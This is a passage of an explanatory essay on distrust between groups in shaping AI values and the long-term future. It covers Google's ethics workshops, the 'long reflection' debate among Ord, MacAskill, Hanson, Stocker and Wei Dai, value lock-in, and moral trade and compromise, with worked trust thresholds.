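Even if outside groups agreed on a text, engineers would have to put it into practice, and they may not trust people who come to discuss values with them. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 70 workshops held at Google between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants. In these "moral imagination" workshops, a team reads a story about the future of its product, role-plays users, regulators and others the product affects, and decides what to do differently.

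Lange and colleagues define epistemic trust as how far the engineers regard a workshop, the people who run it and its content as credible, relevant and useful. They use notes, observations and interviews to identify 23 ways in which it can fail. Some engineers suspected a hidden agenda, and facilitators faced the question "Are you imposing your values on us?" Others had taken ethics training that seemed irrelevant to their work. In one session, a facilitator made a mistake about how the team's system worked, and several people visibly withdrew. A colleague with more technical knowledge won them back by admitting the error and showing that the ethical point still held.

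Differences in rank also caused problems. In another workshop, a senior manager spoke first and used the ethical questions to justify decisions he had already made, while the junior engineers kept quiet. The facilitators then collected written answers before anyone spoke, and by the afternoon junior staff were openly challenging him. A federation lawyer and a parish volunteer at the same table might need a similar rule.

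Teams that worked well together sometimes agreed too quickly and examined the issues less thoroughly. An easy consensus between friendly delegates may therefore mean that they avoided a difficult clause, which members of their groups will discover later.

The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is limited and call their list a set of hypotheses. Teams volunteered, so the most resistant engineers did not take part, and nobody measured whether the workshops changed the products. Several of the researchers worked for Google, and they were partly judging a method they had developed. The most practical finding is that commitments kept getting attention when they were written into a team's ordinary planning documents, while workshops that ended in general discussion had little lasting effect.

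The researchers also point out a risk in winning engineers' trust. The easiest way to win it is to present ethics as good for the product, but facilitators who always do this may lose the ability to say that a product should not exist. The facilitators worked for the same company as the engineers, and neither the churches nor the federation would have taken part. A team could leave such a workshop confident that it had considered everyone's values, while the groups left out would have only the company's assurance that it had.

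## Distrust and decisions about the long-term future

If the churches and the civil-liberties federation dislike how a model's constitution works, they can ask the developer to change it next year, but nobody could recall self-copying probes that had left for other galaxies, and perhaps nobody could overrule an AI system far more capable than people. Decisions to launch such probes or build such a system could cause value lock-in, where one set of values becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Some philosophers therefore want humanity to postpone these decisions until it better understands what is valuable.

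### The long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill call this period of postponement the long reflection. They worry because people in the past were badly wrong about morality and very sure of themselves. MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was deeply committed to ethics but defended slavery because he thought some people could not have good lives without it. People alive today probably make mistakes of the same kind, and if they settled the galaxy now, they would take those mistakes with them.

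In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security, where any catastrophe that would end or ruin its future is very unlikely. It would then reflect, and only afterwards commit itself to one vision of the future. Ord thought the reflection might take centuries or more. MacAskill has suggested perhaps a million years, and on another occasion imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. Ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue in the meantime. Before each irreversible step, people would need enough confidence in the general direction, but not a final answer.

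Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could reach a long reflection without first making some of the choices it meant to postpone. Removing the risk of nuclear war, for example, might take a world government or a single state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. People would want to think carefully before creating either, and might be unable to get rid of it later.

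Stocker also doubts that the reflection would last. He asks why 500 generations would make sacrifices for people more remote from them than the builders of the Pyramids are from us. A group that expected to gain by exploring the galaxy first could do so without waiting. The more likely this seems, the less anyone else gains by waiting, so Stocker concludes that everyone would put the chance of finishing the reflection at zero. Only authoritarian institutions could then hold people back.

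Zero is too low if the groups are in an assurance game, because groups that expect each other to wait will wait. But they would need a great deal of trust. Suppose 20 groups have the same payoffs as the churches and the federation, and any one of them can end the reflection for all. Each group will then wait only if it is at least 2/3 sure that all 19 others will. If the others are equally reliable and decide independently, each has to be about 98 per cent likely to wait. The risk also grows with time. If each generation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking off the reflection, the chance that at least one of 500 generations would do so is about 39 per cent.

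### Acting first out of fear

Stocker mostly has in mind groups that want a prize for themselves, but he also mentions the Allies in the Second World War, who may have had good reason to develop nuclear weapons to deny them to the Axis powers. Stocker does not say so, but by the same reasoning, a group that expects others to capture the long reflection has a reason to act first, or to lock in its own values while it still can.

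Suppose that locking in their present values now is worth only 60 to the churches, because they accept that they may be wrong about some things. If they wait, a fair reflection that corrects their mistakes would be worth 90 to them, and a reflection controlled by the federation would be worth 10. Waiting is better for them only if they think the chance of a fair reflection is more than 5/8. Churches that put the chance at one half would expect 50 from waiting, so they would lock in values that they suspect are partly mistaken.

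A guarantee that their communities can carry on, whatever the reflection concludes, could change the churches' minds. A captured reflection might then still be worth 40 to them, and the chance they need would fall to 2/5. But a guarantee that nobody can withdraw is itself a small lock-in. Ord accepts that some lock-in is necessary. He would fix a few protections in place to keep everything else open, perhaps as constitutions do, by making them very difficult but still possible to change.

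The obvious guarantee is a veto over ending the reflection. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) warns that if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could refuse and the regime might continue forever. He expects people to get used to a static world of discussion about values until many consider it ideal. The churches and the federation would each want a veto because they distrust each other, but the veto that persuaded them to start the reflection could let either side prevent it from ending.

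Hanson's broader objection is that irreversible change is common. Within a few decades, many small choices about work, family and technology add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a far more intrusive world government than preventing nuclear war or pandemics would.

Ord considers this a straw man. He says that neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over, and that they only want to delay radical steps such as building superintelligent AI or spreading through the galaxy. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, so the two disagree less than his title suggests. But Ord's reply doesn't answer the whole objection. Small changes could still lead a society to a future it never chose while everyone watched the large ones. Someone would also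 have to decide which technologies count as radical, and a group whose favourite project was included would want to know who had made that decision.

### Wei Dai's Long Self-Correction

In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), the computer engineer Wei Dai also wants humanity to wait, because he believes people are currently too flawed to build very powerful AI, oversee it or serve as the pattern for its values. He considers these flaws a bigger problem than a shortage of time. He complains that an AI pause leaves open how long it should last and what it is for, while "long reflection" suggests that people just need to think for longer.

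Dai lists many human flaws. People have no workable theory of morality, and they are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy without realizing it. Flattery and plausible ideologies easily mislead them. Power and status, which one person can often gain only at another's expense, motivate them far more than they admit when they discuss how to improve the future.

If Dai is right, even an honest group may be unable to keep its promises. The federation might sincerely promise to keep the debate open and then close it after 50 years, certain that it had found the answer. Dai cites the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as an example of people who overrated their own competence while trying to do as much good as possible. One reader replied that FTX looked more like fraud and bad incentives. The same reader thought the real bottleneck was that people are bad at large-scale coordination, which Dai mentions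 only in passing. Without such coordination, the reader argued, people can neither contain the risks nor correct themselves.

Dai is hopeful because people have made moral progress over a very long time, though he finds the reasons for it mysterious. He would preserve the conditions in which this happened and give nobody the power to derail it permanently.

Ord replied beneath Dai's post that he saw the two proposals as parts of the same thing. Like Dai, he had imagined the reflection taking place before superintelligent AI, and he is counting on the messy process by which philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality over thousands of years. They still disagree about what should come first. Ord wants to deal with urgent dangers before reflecting, though he calls this a simplification. Dai doubts that humanity can be secure until it has corrected most of its flaws,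 because flawed people could lock in a mistake or end the process too soon. Ord expects these problems to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

Ord would also be cautious about giving the process a formal structure, since that might increase the risk of getting stuck. An informal process has no committee for the federation to capture, but the churches would have no rules to check, so they would struggle to tell whether they were losing an argument fairly or because someone had rigged the process.

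Several readers disliked Dai's name for the idea, "The Long Correction". One said it sounded Orwellian, and another pointed out that jails are "correctional facilities". These are only a few comments, but they show how a suspicious group might hear the proposal. The churches might assume that somebody else plans to correct them, when Dai means that everyone has to correct themselves.

### Trade between moral views

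Groups that never agree on moral questions could still make deals. Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes exchanges made possible by people's different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about the suffering of farm animals, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to the same cause if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it.

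Opponents can also trade. If Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity, their gifts roughly cancel out. Both would rather see the combined $2,000 go to Oxfam.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applies this reasoning to a struggle over the whole future. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of being first to control an extremely capable AI and impose its values. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, so each side's expected value is 50.

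They could compromise instead. The welfarists might remove only 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. If each side values this outcome at 60, where complete victory is worth 100, both get 60 for certain.

But each side is sure of getting 60 only if both are sure to keep the deal. If a side that is betrayed gets 0, the deal is worth 60 times the chance that the other side keeps it. That has to be at least 50, so the chance must be at least 5/6. A side that was 80 per cent sure the other would keep the deal would expect 48 from it and go on fighting. The table shows how the required chance changes if one assumption changes.

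| Assumption | Chance of the deal holding at which it pays |
|---|---|
| Tomasik's figures, with 0 after a betrayal | 5/6 |
| A betrayed side keeps a 20 per cent chance of winning | 3/4 |
| The struggle damages the prize, so each side expects only 40 from it | 2/3 |
| A better compromise is worth 80 to each side | 5/8 |

The last row matters for the churches and the federation because a mediator who cannot increase their trust in each other may still be able to find terms they value more. They would need less trust to accept those terms.

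Tomasik admits that such bargains reflect each side's power rather than fairness, since a side will not accept less than it expects to win by fighting. A side whose chances later improved would be tempted to break the deal. He also notes that offering people money for something they hold sacred tends to make them less willing to compromise, but they may trade one sacred value for another. For example, churches that refused money might still consider a promise to protect religious schools.

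Distance would make cheating easier. Tomasik imagines a congress for our cluster of galaxies, with decisions that would take 55 million years to reach the cluster's edges. If the congress sent inspectors, the inhabitants of a distant galaxy might destroy them. He thinks the factions should either divide things up before anyone leaves or settle every galaxy with a mixture of factions strong enough to keep each other in check. The second plan resembles the fishery at Alanya, where the people with the most to lose enforced the rules. Even this plan might not last, because Tomasik doubts that goals would stay the same over billions of years.

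### Would they have done it anyway?

Ord calls a lack of trust the major practical obstacle to moral trade and divides trust into two kinds. One kind, factual trust, is confidence that the other side is doing what it promised. If Paul has agreed with Victoria to change what he eats, she cannot watch every meal, but she could check from time to time and call off the deal if he was cheating. They could also each set aside money to forfeit if they broke their word.

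Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other side would not have done the same thing without the deal. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria gains nothing from their deal. She cannot find this out by checking what he eats, and contract law does not help. Even Paul may not know what he would have eaten three years from now without the deal. Ord thinks such deals work best over short periods, between friends or people of known good character who can believe each other's honest guesses.

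Together, the two doubts can make a deal not worth accepting even when either one alone would not. Suppose Paul's vegetarianism is worth $900 a year to Victoria, and the deal costs her $600 whether or not he keeps it. If she is 75% sure that he will keep it and has no other doubt, the deal is worth $675 to her, so she should accept. If she is also only 75% sure that he would otherwise have kept eating meat, and the two doubts are independent, the deal is worth about $506, and she should refuse.

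Counterfactual trust would be especially hard for hostile groups, because each gains by pretending to want things it can then trade away. The federation could announce that it would demand that ten-year-olds get frank answers about contraception, then drop the demand in return for something it really wanted. The churches could verify every word of the final text and still not know whether the federation had given up anything it cared about.

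Moral conviction can make people better or worse partners. Ord points out that people who judge acts only by their consequences may think it wrong to keep a deal that nobody can enforce if breaking it would not hurt their reputation. Someone who believes that lying and breaking promises are simply forbidden is easier to trade with. If the federation knows that the churches believe this, the churches' inflexibility could be an advantage in a negotiation.

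Real moral trades have mostly been small. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. In 2000, for example, a supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely fought state could vote for Al Gore while a Gore supporter elsewhere voted for Nader. Thousands of people posted offers. Because the ballot is secret, they had to rely on a stranger's word, but each risked only one vote.

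### Convergence or compromise

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how much trade could achieve over the very long run. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible. Humanity might reach one if most people came to the correct moral view and acted on it, but MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this unlikely.

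Much of the agreement between people today is about things such as health and wealth, which are useful whatever people ultimately want. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values the satisfaction of desires both want to cure malaria. With much better technology, the first might aim for a life of undifferentiated bliss and the second for something different. People also adjust their views to fit in. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

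People have not reflected very much so far, so their views may still be close even if further reflection would drive them far apart. Similarly, two walkers who leave the same place in slightly different directions are still close after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. AI advisers would let everyone reflect further without making their views develop in the same direction.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think this holds whether or not there are moral facts independent of what anyone believes. If such facts exist, they may be so strange that people would refuse to act on them. Without such facts, people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would still have to settle which of countless possible experiences was best.

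MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in a small minority reaching the correct view. If most other people want something like a pleasant version of ordinary life, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have the other reachable galaxies, and both would get almost everything they wanted. Where two groups need the same resources, they might create something that satisfies both, such as a society whose members are very happy and very wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, which would remove the problem of mutual distrust.

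A contract enforced by AI would deal with Ord's factual trust, provided every group could be sure that the AI did not secretly favour another. The groups still would not know what each would have done without the contract. They would also have to get through the period before such contracts existed, when fear gives them a reason to act first.

### What would remain among groups that trusted each other

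MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several obstacles that have little to do with trust. One is that a very rich group may value each additional galaxy as much as the last. Two such groups have little to trade unless they want different kinds of galaxy or can use the same one together. Tomasik imagines a group that wants one enormous happy brain and thinks that doubling its size would make it four times as valuable. Half the universe would give this group a quarter of the value of the whole, while an even chance at all of it is worth half, so the group would rather fight than split the universe, even if it trusted its opponent to keep a deal.

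Similar groups may have less to offer each other than very different ones. Even if they were completely honest with each other, two religions that each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god would gain less from a bargain than either would from one with environmentalists.

A majority could also ban what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, compares this to rich countries outlawing psychedelic drugs, which someone who cared only about pleasure might consider among the best things money can buy. Because the majority can do this without breaking a promise or hiding its reasons, trusting it more would not protect the minority, which needs a right that the vote cannot override.

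Concentrated power is partly a problem of trust. If one government controlled everything, its subjects would have nothing to bargain with and depend on its good faith. But even a government that deserved their trust could sincerely hold the wrong values, and the fewer people who share power, the less likely that any of them holds the right ones.

Threats pose a different problem because they work only when the victim believes them. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. A contract that she could not break would make her threats more convincing as well as her promises, so technology that solved the problem of distrust could make the problem of threats worse. Alice and Bob could agree never to threaten each other, but Alice has no reason to agree if she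 gains by making threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. They warn that if groups carried out even a small share of their threats, the future could lose most of its value according to many moral views.

Given these obstacles, the philosopher MacAskill guesses that a future in which humanity survives will achieve, on average, only 5 to 10 per cent of its potential value. This is his own judgement, and he has revised it more than once.

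Someone who accepted this pessimism might seek as much power as possible, since nobody else would pursue her values. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this argument. On their figures, a person who began with a billionth of the world's power and increased her share a hundredfold would add only about a millionth of what the future would be worth to her if she controlled all of it. They think she should act mainly on the assumption that many people would come to share the correct view under good conditions, because far more value is then at stake and she could do more by helping everyone to survive and choose well.

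That is a good reply to an ordinary person, but a much weaker one to a government or an AI company that thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of controlling the future, because it could gain far more than a millionth by improving its odds. If it also expects its rivals to impose their values, it has the strongest reason to lock in its own, and it is among the few that might be able to do so.
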